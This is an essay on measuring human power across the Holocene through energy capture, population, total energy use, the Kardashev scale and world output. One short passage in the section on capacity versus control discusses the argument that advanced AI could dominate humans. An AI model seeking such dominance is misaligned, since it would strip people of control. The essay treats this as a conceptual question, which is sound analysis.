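# Measuring the growth of human power over the Holocene

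## What it means to measure human power over 12,000 years

The Holocene is the current geological epoch, which followed the last ice age. It began 11,700 years before the year 2000, or about 9700 BCE. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), which defines the units of geological time, places the boundary at a layer in a Greenland ice core, as Gibbard (2018) announced in *Formal subdivision of the Holocene Series/Epoch*. The layer records a warming of the climate rather than anything people did, but the boundary is a convenient starting point for a history of human power because most of what separates a modern person's life from a forager's came after it.

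At the start of the epoch nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming then developed independently in several places, including southwest Asia, around the headwaters of the Euphrates and Tigris, and China, between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. By about 3000 BCE Egypt and Mesopotamia had states that kept written records. For most of the next five thousand years people relied on muscle, wood, wind and water for energy. In the 18th century British entrepreneurs learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion, and fossil fuels broke a limit that farming empires had pressed against for nearly 2,000 years, according to Ian Morris's *Social Development* (2010). In 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and hydrogen bombs followed in 1952.

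One group of scientists wanted to end the Holocene at that last date and begin a new epoch, the Anthropocene, marked by fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch* reports that the responsible subcommission rejected the idea in March 2024, with 12 of its 18 members voting no. The ICS and its parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), upheld the vote, so the Holocene still officially includes both foragers and nuclear powers. Their joint statement adds that "Anthropocene" will stay in use informally.

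How much human power grew depends heavily on what one counts. By Morris's figures, energy use per person in the most developed part of the West rose by a factor of about two and a half during the 20th century, while the destructive power available to the same societies rose by a factor of fifty. These figures measure different things, so anyone estimating the growth of power has to decide which of them, if either, is the right measure.

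### Capacity and control over others

Political theorists have argued for decades about what power is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes their disagreements as deep and seemingly intractable. One of the main disagreements matters a great deal for measuring human power over 12,000 years.

One sense of power is capacity, or "power to", which is the ability to bring about a wide range of results, regardless of who else is affected. Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defended it by citing the word's etymology. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

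The other sense of power is control over others, or "power over". The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Both were writing about people, and their definitions must be broadened to cover other species. Humans rarely get a wild animal to do anything, but they do decide whether it has a forest to live in. Here, control over others therefore means the ability to decide what happens to other agents or species when interests conflict.

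The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives a simple example of how capacity differs from control over others. A researcher develops a cure for cancer. The cure makes her rich, which increases the range of things she can do, and makes other people healthier, which increases the range of things they can do. Everyone gains capacity and nobody loses any. Control over others cannot grow in this way, because when two parties disagree, at most one of them can decide what happens.

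Control is not always bad for those under it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the team's training and decides who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team. The definition above mentions a conflict of interests because control is hard to tell from cooperation without one.

Theorists also disagree about how the two kinds of power are related. Some, including Steven Lukes in his later work, treat control as one capacity among many, the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Pitkin, think the two concepts are fundamentally different and should not be merged. The disagreement matters little for measurement. Even if control is a kind of capacity, a society can gain many others without gaining that one, and a measure that adds them all together will hide whether control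 has grown.

The question arises for AI because of the second species argument, which holds that advanced AI could dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. That argument depends on what kind of power gave humans their position. Bales shows that the kind matters because inferring "humans will lose power" directly from "AI systems will gain capacity" switches between two meanings of "power".

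Measuring a society's power does not imply praise for it. Morris gives the example of Japan, whose people today have mastered their surroundings far more thoroughly than their medieval ancestors had, but are not necessarily wiser, worthier or happier.

### Choices behind every measure

Measuring human power requires deciding whether to measure the power of the average person, the leading society or the whole species. These measures can give very different answers. If each person comes to use five times as much energy and the population grows a thousandfold, power per person has grown by a factor of five, while the power of the species has grown by a factor of five thousand. The population could also grow while each person became poorer, so that the two measures moved in opposite directions.

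Morris scores only what he calls core regions, the most developed parts of East and West at each date, because an average for the whole West in 1900 would combine industrial England with Russia's serfs and Mexico's peons. This suits his purpose, which is to explain why the West came to dominate the world. But his Western core is Egypt in 3000 BCE, the central Mediterranean in 1 CE, Britain and France in 1800 and the United States in 2000, so the curve tracks the most developed region at each date rather than the history of any one society.

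A second decision is whether to measure power as an absolute amount or as a share. The political theorist Peter Morriss (not Ian Morris) argued that people who equate power with resources commit a "vehicle fallacy" because they mistake the thing that carries power for the power itself. A suitcase of banknotes, for example, is no use on a desert island. If he is right, this is a problem for almost every long-run measure, since energy, land, livestock and warheads are all resources. Dowding (2008) replied in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that there is no fallacy so long as one measures resources in relation to what others hold. The power of money depends on its distribution. If everyone's savings double, each person can still outbid only the people they could outbid before.

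Dowding's reply seems right for control over others, where what matters is the comparison with a rival, but less obviously right for capacity. A household that gets electric light can do more in the evenings, even if every other household gets it on the same day.

A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one that starts at 1 per cent can grow at most a hundredfold, while an absolute amount has no such limit. A share can also rise when the absolute amount stays the same. If humans have 10 units of something and all other animals have 90, and the animals' total then falls to 10, the human share rises from 10 to 50 per cent even though humans still have 10 units. Whether that counts as a growth of human power presumably depends on whether humans caused the fall.

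Some measures of power are stocks and others are flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the timber standing in a forest or the warheads in a store. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the wood that grows each year or the kilocalories that a person uses each day. People can cut timber faster than it grows for a while, so a high flow may be a sign that a stock is running out. An arsenal can add nothing to any yearly total for decades, then release its energy in minutes. Yearly energy use and the size of an arsenal have different units, so comparing them in a table makes sense only if the table specifies a length of time.

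The last choice is whether to define power as an ability or as the actual use of that ability. Dahl's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it, covers only power that someone exercises. In 1974 Lukes objected that defining power as an ability obscures its conflictual side, the fact that people exercise it over other people. He later came to think that power is a potential "that may never be actualized". Bales also counts the ability to control someone as power over them, whether or not it is exercised.

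A measure of power that counts only actual use would put the contribution of nuclear weapons at zero for every year after 1945, when a state last used one in war, even though they have shaped the behaviour of governments ever since. For most of the Holocene, however, use is all that the evidence can reveal, because archaeologists find the remains of what people ate, burned and built, not of what they could have done but chose not to.

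### Growth factors and two kinds of scale

The growth factor of a measure is its later value divided by its earlier value. A rise from 4 to 20 is a growth factor of 5. The units cancel, so one can compare the growth of energy use with the growth of cities. Growth factors over successive periods multiply, so a fivefold rise followed by a twofold rise makes a tenfold rise.

Suppose a measure stands at 1 at the start of some history, 10 halfway through and 100 at the end. The first half adds 9 and the second half adds 90, which is 91 per cent of the total rise. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts added, so the graph looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply near the end.

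On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal growth factors. The measure grew tenfold in each half of the period, from 1 to 10 and then from 10 to 100. The base-10 logarithms of these values are 0, 1 and 2, so the graph is a straight line and each half accounts for half of the climb.

Both graphs are correct. The linear graph shows how much people added, and the logarithmic graph shows how many times over they multiplied what they had. On a linear graph, however, the latest period of a steadily multiplying series always looks exceptional, so the people living in it will see their own age as exceptional, whenever that is. If the series continues for another period of the same length, to 1,000, the newest period accounts for 90 per cent of the rise. The period that used to look steep now accounts for 9 per cent and looks like part of the flat stretch before it.

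A bend on a logarithmic graph is better evidence that something changed. If the rise from 1 to 10 took 10,000 years and the rise from 10 to 100 took only 200, growth went from about 0.02 per cent a year to about 1.2 per cent, and the line becomes fifty times steeper. This pattern is closer to the real Holocene than the even series is. Morris plots his estimates of energy use per person in the West on both scales. On the linear scale, nearly nine-tenths of the rise since 14,000 BCE comes after 1700. On the logarithmic scale, about half does, which is still a large share for three of the 160 centuries.

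Growth factors have their own weaknesses. They are very sensitive to the starting value, which is usually the number historians know least about. If the true figure at the beginning of the invented series was 2 instead of 1, the total growth factor drops from 100 to 50, though the correction would barely show on a linear graph. Morris acknowledges that combining the early evidence calls for "constant guesswork". Growth factors are also undefined for anything that started at zero, such as nuclear explosive power, and a logarithmic scale cannot show zero.

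### Three tests

Human power can be measured in many ways, and whether a measure is good depends on what one wants to know. But three tests for judging a measure cover most of what people mean when they call humans powerful.

One criterion is breadth, meaning whether the measure tracks the ability to do many different things. This is the test for capacity. Bales uses a definition of power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, with money as his standard example. Energy looks promising for the same reason, since people can use it to cook, plough, smelt or fly. The height of the tallest building would be a poor measure because, although it has risen enormously since the first farmers, it directly tracks only the ability to put up tall buildings.

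Another test is whether the measure shows who prevails in a conflict. This test concerns control over others, and a measure can pass on breadth but fail here. Around 1200, China stood above the West on Morris's index, which combines energy, cities, information technology and war-making. The Mongols, whose homeland had nothing like China's cities, completed their conquest of China in 1279. One lost war does not refute a measure, since the stronger side sometimes loses, but a measure that regularly ranked the loser higher would be useless as a guide to control.

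The remaining test is for false positives, which are things that score as powerful but plainly are not. A hurricane releases a huge amount of energy but has no aims, so energy alone is not sufficient for power. Measures of state power have also produced doubtful results. Tellis and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, point out that some aggregate indicators classified the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. Iraq lost a war in about six weeks in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year.

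The test for false positives can be circular, because it relies on judging how powerful something is before measuring it. If a measure ranks something surprisingly high, one person may conclude that the measure is wrong, and another that the thing is more powerful than they had thought. The test therefore works best on cases where almost everyone agrees, like the hurricane. Iraq is a less clear case because it was strong compared with Kuwait, which it had overrun in 1990, but weak compared with the coalition that drove it out.

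## Energy captured per person

A natural first measure of capacity is the energy available to each person. The broadest version of this measure is energy capture, which covers all the energy people take from their surroundings. Morris counts food, the feed of animals that people work or eat, every kind of fuel from firewood to uranium, wind and water power, and the raw materials of houses, clothes, pots and tools. Income statistics cover much less. For example, they omit the firewood a peasant gathers for herself, because she earns and spends nothing in gathering it.

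Energy capture is usually measured in kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, the same unit that food packets call "calories". Morris estimates that a forager in southwest Asia captured 5,000 kcal a day in 10,000 BCE and an American captured 230,000 kcal a day in 2000 CE, a 46-fold increase. Energy per unit of time is power in the physicist's sense, so these figures convert directly into watts, about 240 watts for the forager and 11 kilowatts for the American.

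### Food and everything else

Very little of that growth came from people eating more. People who eat much less than 2,000 kcal a day for long become too weak to work and die early, while those who eat much more than 3,000 become obese and also tend to die early. Food energy can rise further only if people feed it to animals first, because it takes about ten calories of feed to produce one calorie of meat. Morris therefore puts a meat-rich modern diet at about 10,000 kcal a day, most of which the person never eats.

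Non-food energy use has no such limit, since people can always heat another room or drive further. Foragers at the end of the Ice Age each used roughly 2,000 kcal of non-food energy a day, and Americans in 2000 used roughly 220,000. That is more than a hundredfold increase, compared with about fivefold for food energy, even with animal feed included.

For most of history, food and non-food energy were poor substitutes for each other. Manure raised yields a little, and carts brought grain from places that had a surplus, but a village with plenty of fuel could still go hungry. When harvests improved, people had more children, and the extra food went to feeding them. Gains in non-food energy lasted better, and over thousands of years they added up to bigger houses, metal tools and more household goods.

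### White's law and Cook's diagram

The idea that energy tracks the progress of civilisation is more than a century old. Smil's *Energy in World History* (1994) starts its account of the modern discussion with the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who wrote on the subject in 1909. In 1943 the anthropologist Leslie White stated the idea as a law, writing that, other things being equal, a culture's development rises in direct proportion to the yearly energy per head that it has "harnessed and put to work".

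Whether energy use drives cultural development or the reverse is unclear. The encyclopedia entry *Culture and Energy Usage* notes that even supporters of energy theories worry about whether a society can choose how much energy it uses, and what would follow if it did. This is a serious problem for a theory of why cultures develop, but less serious for a measure, which can be useful without being a cause.

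White thought that domesticating plants and animals had raised energy per head, but how much it did so depends on which energy is counted. The main source of mechanical work on an early farm was still the farmer's own body, as it had been for foragers, so the first farmers gained almost no mechanical energy. The rise is clear only if fuel and materials are counted too.

The best-known early numbers came from the geoscientist Earl Cook, who wrote about industrial society in Scientific American's *Vol 225 Issue 3* (1971). His article was largely about the present. Cook noted that the United States, with 6 per cent of the world's people, used 35 per cent of its energy, and he argued that disposing of waste heat would eventually limit growth. But historians remember the article for its diagram of six stages of human development. Purdue University's *Reading 7*, which reproduces the diagram, gives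 a place and a date for each stage: people in East Africa a million years ago, who had only the energy in their food; hunters in Europe; farmers in the Fertile Crescent in 5000 BCE; northwest Europeans in 1400; the English in 1875; and modern Americans.

Cook estimated that each person captured 12,000 kcal a day in the farming societies of 5000 BCE, 26,000 in the Europe of 1400 and 77,000 in the industrial society of the later 19th century. The modern end of the scale was never in much doubt. In *Impact of Energy Demands*, Cambel put the average American around the time Cook was writing at roughly 200,000 kcal a day, compared with 2,000 for early humans. Estimates for the stages in between were much less certain, and Morris points out that Cook named no sources for them.

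### How Morris built his series

In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) called energy capture the "bottom line" for measuring what societies can do. He started from Cook's figures and asked how far the actual cores of East and West departed from them. He began with the dates he knew most about rather than working forward from the Ice Age.

The figure for 2000 comes from United Nations statistics. For 1900 and 1800, Morris combined records of fuel use with population figures and estimates of households' unrecorded use of wood, straw and other plant matter. For 1700, he chose 32,000 kcal a day by ruling out higher and lower figures. If northwest Europeans had already captured more than 35,000, the growth left for the 18th century would have been too small to supply its new industry and transport. If they had captured less than 30,000, the expansion of trade and farming since 1400 would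 be hard to explain.

He then moved back in time to ancient Rome, where the evidence conflicts. The historian Walter Scheidel calculated how much wheat a day's wages could buy, and his results for the city of Rome ranged from 15,500 kcal to more than 43,000. Another method is to estimate the whole empire's income and divide it by the population. The highest figure of this kind, Angus Maddison's for Italy alone, is equivalent to about 12,700 kcal a day.

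Morris thinks the income estimates are far too low because of how historians construct them. Historians begin with the food a body needs and add a "step-up" for everything else, which never exceeds 75 per cent. Cook's figure for advanced farmers implies a step-up of over 300 per cent. Roman Italy also left behind an unusual quantity of things, including iron tools, mass-produced pottery and large houses with plumbing. One rubbish heap in Rome, Monte Testaccio, contains the remains of about 25 million pots. Morris suspects the right step-up is about 400 per cent, which gives 31,000 kcal.

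Morris next estimated energy use among the foragers of about 14,000 BCE. They must have eaten at least 2,000 kcal a day. He adds about 2,000 for non-food uses, for a total of about 4,000, because archaeologists would find fewer remains if non-food use had been much lower and richer ones if it had been much higher. Morris considers this estimate firmer than any later one until the 18th century, because anthropologists have measured energy use among living foragers. A separate calculation in *Question* (Turchin 2020) supports him. It allows a forager about 115 watts of food and 100 watts of cooking fuel, or about 4,400 kcal a day.

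Morris then filled the remaining gaps, mostly by comparing settlements. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE lie beneath a sturdier mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a typical house at Tell Madhhur in Iraq covered 170 square metres and had a courtyard. Remains like these show that energy capture rose, but they can't be converted into kilocalories, so Morris also required his estimates to be consistent with one another. For example, he replaced Cook's estimate of 12,000 kcal for 5000 BCE with 8,000, because growth from 12,000 would have raised energy capture to the Roman peak by the Bronze Age.

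The table gives Morris's estimates for the West at selected dates.

| Date | Western core region | kcal per person per day | Multiple of 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 5,000 | 1 |
| 5000 BCE | Southwest Asia | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| 3000 BCE | Egypt | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| 1300 BCE | Egypt, Mesopotamia, Anatolia | 21,500 | 4.3 |
| 1000 BCE | Egypt | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| 1 CE | Central Mediterranean | 31,000 | 6.2 |
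| 800 CE | Egypt, Syria, Iraq | 25,000 | 5.0 |
| 1500 | Atlantic coast of Europe | 27,000 | 5.4 |
| 1700 | France, Britain, Netherlands | 32,000 | 6.4 |
| 1800 | France, Britain | 38,000 | 7.6 |
| 1900 | Germany, France, Britain, United States | 92,000 | 18.4 |
| 2000 | United States | 230,000 | 46 |

By these figures, energy per person grew 7.6-fold in the nearly 12,000 years before 1800 and another sixfold in the 200 years after. Economics from the Top Down's *Why America Won't Be Great Again* (2020) uses the ancient part of the series but warns that it is closer to a back-of-the-envelope estimate than a measurement, which seems fair.

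### The agrarian ceiling

Morris estimates that neither end of Eurasia captured much more than 30,000 kcal per person per day between about 1 and 1600 CE. The West reached 31,000 under Rome and fell to 25,000 by 700. The East reached 30,500 in 1200, under the Song dynasty, and fell to 29,000 by 1400. Morris calls this level a ceiling on what a farming society could achieve.

This is because such a society gets its energy from food, feed and firewood, which all grow on land. A field used to grow oats for horses cannot also grow wheat or trees. The historian E. A. Wrigley called such economies "organic", in contrast to those that run on fossil fuels. Coal mining takes up hardly any farmland, and the energy it supplies does not depend on how much grows that year.

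Coal alone was not enough, however, since Cook's Europeans of 1400 already burned some. In 1800 the most developed parts of China used a great deal of it for heating and cooking, but they lacked steam power, and Morris puts the Eastern core at only 36,000 kcal. Engines let fuel do the work of muscles, and during the 19th century better transport, food processing and fertilisers finally let people turn non-food energy into food on a large scale. Kander and colleagues (2014) write in *Power to the People* that no earlier transformation matched the last two centuries in scale and intensity.

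The shift to fossil fuels took longer than the curve suggests. Morris roughly estimates that they supplied 7,000 of the Western core's 38,000 kcal in 1800 and 41,000 of its 92,000 in 1900, so more than half of the energy still came from plants in 1900. Energy from wood and other non-food plant matter had risen from 25,000 to 43,000 kcal over the century, which is surprising because Morris also thinks much of the century's industrial output went into replacing these materials.

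The 30,000 kcal ceiling may also not have applied to farming societies in general. Morris cites figures from the energy historian Vaclav Smil showing that people in northwest Europe and North America in the 18th century burned three to six tonnes of wood per person each year. Morris converts this to about 21,700 to 43,400 kcal a day, so at the upper end firewood alone exceeds 30,000 kcal. The limit therefore seems to apply to crowded farming societies, since colonists with plenty of forest nearby could exceed it until they had used up the wood.

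### How much energy did the Romans use?

The Roman figure determines the height of the whole middle of the curve, and other scholars' estimates of it are very different. In a 2010 book, Smil suggested that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did. That would put Roman use at 4,600 to 7,700 kcal per person per day, little more than Morris's estimate for foragers. Smil assumed that a Roman used only 180 to 200 kg of wood a year. Morris replied that this could not be reconciled with the archaeology, or with Smil's own figures for wood use in other farming societies.

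Smil later moved some way towards Morris's estimate. Strata of the World's *Book* (2018), a review of Smil's 2017 book, gives about 650 kg of wood per person per year for the city of Rome in 200 CE, compared with 1,750 kg for medieval London. At the energy content implied by Smil's earlier figures, 650 kg a year is about 6,400 kcal a day. If food and feed added about 6,000 kcal, as Morris's estimate implies, the total is a little over 12,000 kcal. Building materials, metals and pottery would have to account for another 18,000 or so to reach Morris's 31,000.

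Turchin estimated that making a one-kilogram steel axe head takes about 50 megajoules, so a peasant who replaces it every five years uses energy at an average rate of 0.3 watts. Morris put a Roman's total use at about 1,500 watts. Metal tools clearly cannot account for a gap of that size, though they may have mattered enormously to their owners. Fuel, draught animals and construction would have to account for nearly all of it, and estimates for fuel, at least, differ widely.

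In Morris's series, energy use per head roughly quadruples between 5000 BCE and the Roman peak. Malanima (2013) rejects this rise altogether in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, arguing that energy use per head in the ancient Mediterranean was the same as in all farming societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the 19th century, since all of them relied on food, firewood and fodder for energy.

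Estimates of Roman income cannot settle the matter. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson (2014) is unconvinced by all of them, partly because historians still disagree about whether the empire had 55 million people or nearly twice as many. He says that converting the empire's output into wheat is probably pointless.

Morris thinks the systematic error in his series is probably less than 20 per cent in either direction. As a test, he lowered the Roman figure to 25,500 kcal, raised some later ones, and found that the curve kept its shape. But estimates of the Roman figure differ by a factor of two or more, and an error there would also affect the Bronze Age figures, which he chose partly to fit it. The start and end of the series are therefore much more reliable than the middle. If, for illustration, farming societies had stayed at about 10,000 kcal until coal arrived, the total growth since 10,000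 BCE would still be 46-fold, but farming would account for a doubling and fossil fuels for a factor of 23.

### Were people in 1800 better off than foragers?

The economic historian Gregory Clark went further than Malanima, arguing in 2007 that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Before the industrial revolution, he argued, population grew whenever people learned to produce more, until living standards fell back to where they had started.

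Skeletal evidence partly supports Clark. Early farmers were generally less healthy than the foragers before them, and men in classical Greece stood about 168 cm tall, roughly the same as men in early modern western Europe 2,000 years later. Morris accepts Clark's argument about food but thinks he overlooks everything else. Greek houses in the fourth century BCE typically had 240 to 320 square metres under their roofs, far more than any forager's camp, and their owners filled them with goods that foragers did not have.

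Clark and Morris are partly answering different questions. Clark's claim is about the average person in the world, while Morris scores the most developed regions, and Londoners in 1800 were not typical of the world. Clark is also asking about welfare. A farmer with a brick house, an iron plough and a poor diet may well have been no happier or healthier than a forager, but could do things that the forager could not. The plough and the house count when measuring capacity, so Morris's argument is stronger on this question, even if his Roman figures are much too high.

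### What energy per person leaves out

Morris's series measures energy capture in the core where it was highest, not the world average, and slides published by the Hoover Institution (2023) label it "peak energy capture". Shell (2016) put world energy use at about 80 gigajoules a person a year, or 52,000 kcal a day, with the United States at almost four times that. If people everywhere started from about 5,000 kcal a day, the world average has grown only ten- or twelvefold, depending on how much food and feed one adds to Shell's figure. But The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C* estimates that world energy use per head grew four- or fivefold in the 20th century, compared with two and a half times in Morris's core.

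Shell's figure for India was 30 gigajoules per person a year, or about 20,000 kcal a day. Even with food and feed added, that is probably below Morris's figure for Roman Italy. Yet many Indians in 2016 had electric light, antibiotics and mobile phones. Either the Roman figure is too high or energy per person is a poor guide to what people can do, and both are probably partly true.

One problem is that the measure counts waste as power. In 2000 the average American captured 230,000 kcal a day and the average Japanese 104,000, but this doesn't mean Americans could do more than twice as much. Some of the difference is heat leaking out of larger houses and fuel burned in heavier cars. Someone who switches from bread to beef captures several times as much food energy but is no stronger. Cold weather also raises the measure without adding power, since people in a cold country must burn more fuel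 just to be as warm as people elsewhere.

Efficiency causes the opposite error. Primary energy is energy in the form in which people first capture it, such as coal at the mine or wood from the forest. Only part of it becomes useful work, such as moving a cart, or useful heat, such as melting the ore in a furnace. Energy capture counts primary energy, so it misses any improvement in how efficiently people use it. *Energy and Civilization* (Smil 2017) describes some large improvements. An 18th-century blast furnace used less than a tenth of the charcoal that its early medieval predecessor needed to make the same amount of iron. A heavy 19th-century horse with iron shoes, a collar harness and a light wagon on a hard road could pull 20 times the load of a smaller, unshod ancestor hauling a heavy cart through mud, without eating 20 times as much.

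If a society doubles its use of fuel while its engines improve from 5 to 40 per cent efficiency, its useful work grows 16-fold. Many conversions have improved in this way, so the 46-fold rise in energy capture probably understates the growth in useful work, perhaps by a lot. White's phrase "put to work" suggests that useful work was closer to what he had in mind. But useful work is harder to estimate, because historians have to guess how efficient a Roman household's hearth was as well as how much wood it burned.

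Some inventions extend what people can do without changing either quantity. A lever lets a person move a stone that was previously too heavy by applying a smaller force over a longer distance, though the work done is the same. According to Smil, traditional Chinese wheelbarrows commonly carried 150 kg, while each bearer of a sedan chair carried at most about 40 kg.

Energy per head is a poor guide to who prevails in a conflict. Morris cites estimates that Neanderthals consumed at least 3,000 kcal a day, and probably closer to 5,500, because they had heavy bodies and lived in cold places. He estimates that modern humans in southwest Asia near the end of the Ice Age captured 4,000 kcal a day for food and everything else together, yet modern humans survived and Neanderthals did not. Elephants are an even clearer counterexample, because they use more energy per head than Romans did but have never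 dominated humans. By a standard rule in biology, an animal's resting energy use in kcal a day is about 70 times its mass in kilograms raised to the power of three quarters. For a four-tonne elephant that is about 35,000 kcal, which is more than Morris estimates a Roman captured from all sources.

Power also depends on how many people work together and how they are organised. In 1832 the architect Auguste de Montferrand raised a 604-tonne granite column in Saint Petersburg with about 2,400 people, 1,700 of them hauling. Smil reports that the lift took 105 minutes and that people's capacity for heavy labour had barely changed since antiquity. Each soldier at the ropes probably used about as much energy as a man digging a ditch.

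## Population, total energy use and world output

Energy per person doesn't reflect population growth, one of the plainest changes of the Holocene. A species can gain a great deal of power by growing in number while its members gain almost none. Imagine a valley that feeds 100 foragers. They take up farming, harvest ten times as much food, and have more children until there are 1,000 people, each eating no better than before. Energy per person has not changed, but the valley's people together capture ten times as much energy. They can put more people to work on an irrigation ditch, or send more to fight a neighbouring valley that still has only 100. A larger population also has more people who might invent something, as the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960.

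Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks, much as Clark does, that most of human history went roughly like this.

### How many people were there?

The table gives world population in millions. The figures come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*.

| Date | HYDE estimate | HYDE's own range | Range in other literature |
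|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 | 1 to 20 |
| 5000 BCE | 19 | 2 to 36 | 5 to 20 |
| 1 CE | 232 | 58 to 406 | 170 to 330 |
| 1000 | 323 | 176 to 568 | 253 to 345 |
| 1700 | 592 | 444 to 740 | 410 to 680 |
| 1800 | 943 | 802 to 1,086 | 890 to 1,000 |
| 1900 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 | 1,571 to 1,710 |
| 2015 | 7,260 | | |

By these estimates, population doubled about every 1,500 years between 10,000 BCE and 1800, and about every 73 years from then until 2015.

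The lowest figure in the table, fewer than 10,000 people on Earth, comes from assuming an error of about 100 per cent, not from evidence that so few people were alive. HYDE's ranges are deliberately wide. The narrower ranges in the last column are less reassuring than they look. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that published totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 per cent. But later authors mostly copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that any of the totals is right.

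In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) traced the sources of six sets of population estimates. HYDE is nearly identical to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, apart from better figures for recent decades and some regional additions. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from decades earlier and, for the period before 10,000 BCE, partly on the population density of modern gorillas. A later reviewer gave most of Colin Clark's 1967 estimates the lowest grade because Clark had assumed growth rates instead of finding data. Jean-Noël Biraben wrote in 1980 that he had drawn a curve through published figures and extended it into the past.

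Genes and archaeological remains offer independent evidence, but Newberry thinks neither is yet good enough to yield a world total. He prefers HYDE for the period since 5000 BCE, but calls the quality of all the long-run estimates surprisingly poor.

### Splitting the growth of total energy

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ) for the first time in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and 600 EJ a year is an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a slightly higher figure of 633 EJ, from the International Energy Agency.

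With about 8.2 billion people alive, 600 EJ a year comes to 48,000 kcal per person per day. That leaves out food and animal feed, which add several thousand more, so 55,000 kcal is a reasonable round figure for everything. At the other end of the Holocene, suppose 5 million people each captured 5,000 kcal, Morris's estimate for southwest Asia in 10,000 BCE. Total energy is population times energy per person:

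| | 10,000 BCE | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5 million | 8.2 billion | 1,640 |
| Energy per person (kcal a day) | 5,000 | 55,000 | 11 |
| Total energy (kcal a day) | 25 billion | 450 trillion | 18,000 |

The early total is about 1.2 gigawatts, close to the electrical output of one large nuclear reactor. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan et al., 2023) gives a similar growth factor, around 20,000 over the last 10,000 years.

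Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives a fair way to divide the growth in total energy use between population and energy use per person. The base-10 logarithm of the population factor, 1,640, is about 3.21, and that of the per-person factor, 11, is about 1.04. Population growth therefore accounts for three-quarters of the logarithmic growth in total energy use. The share stays between 70 and 80 per cent for any starting population between 1 and 20 million.

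Fossil fuels seem to have increased the contribution of energy use per person to the growth in total energy use, but population growth still contributes more. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold in the last 75 years. Population grew by a factor of about 3.2 over the same period, so energy use per person did not quite double, and population growth still accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

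People probably used about as much energy in the last 75 years as in the nearly 12,000 years before 1800. If demand rose steadily to six times its starting level over those 75 years, they used about 21,000 EJ, excluding food. Interpolating between HYDE's population estimates gives about 1.1 trillion person-years (one person living for one year) from 10,000 BCE to 1800. At a guessed average of 10,000 kcal per person per day, people used about 17,000 EJ in that period, though the error in this guess could be large.

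These totals, like the figures for energy per person, include wasted energy. Fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, and about two-thirds of their energy is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by their total energy use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation the output of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned these types into a continuous scale:

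K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, Type II to 10²⁶ and Type III to 10³⁶. Each step of 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold increase in power.

Humanity used energy at a rate of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025, which gives a Kardashev rating of K = 0.73. Adding food and feed changes only the third decimal place. The 5 million people alive in 10,000 BCE rate 0.31, so humanity's rating has risen by a little over 0.4 during the Holocene.

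Reaching Type I on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale would require about 500 times as much energy as people use now. Nachtrieb and Smith put average growth in energy use between 1964 and 2024 at 2.1 per cent a year, and at that rate reaching Type I would take about 300 years. Energy use would then equal only about 6 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so Sagan's Type I falls well short of Kardashev's description.

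The scale restates total energy use in different units, so it has the same weaknesses. It is useful mainly for showing that an 18,000-fold increase can still be small compared with what is physically available.

### Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services that people produce in a year. It has a clear advantage over energy as a measure because it can rise when people find better uses for the same fuel. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy grew 14-fold over the 75 years in which energy demand grew sixfold.

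Nobody recorded gross world product before modern times, so economists have had to estimate it. Angus Maddison did so for 1 CE, 1000, 1500 and a series of later dates. He put bare subsistence at about $400 per person per year, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

In 1998, the economist Brad DeLong estimated world income per head back to one million BCE. He found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He applied this relationship to estimates of ancient population growth to infer ancient incomes.

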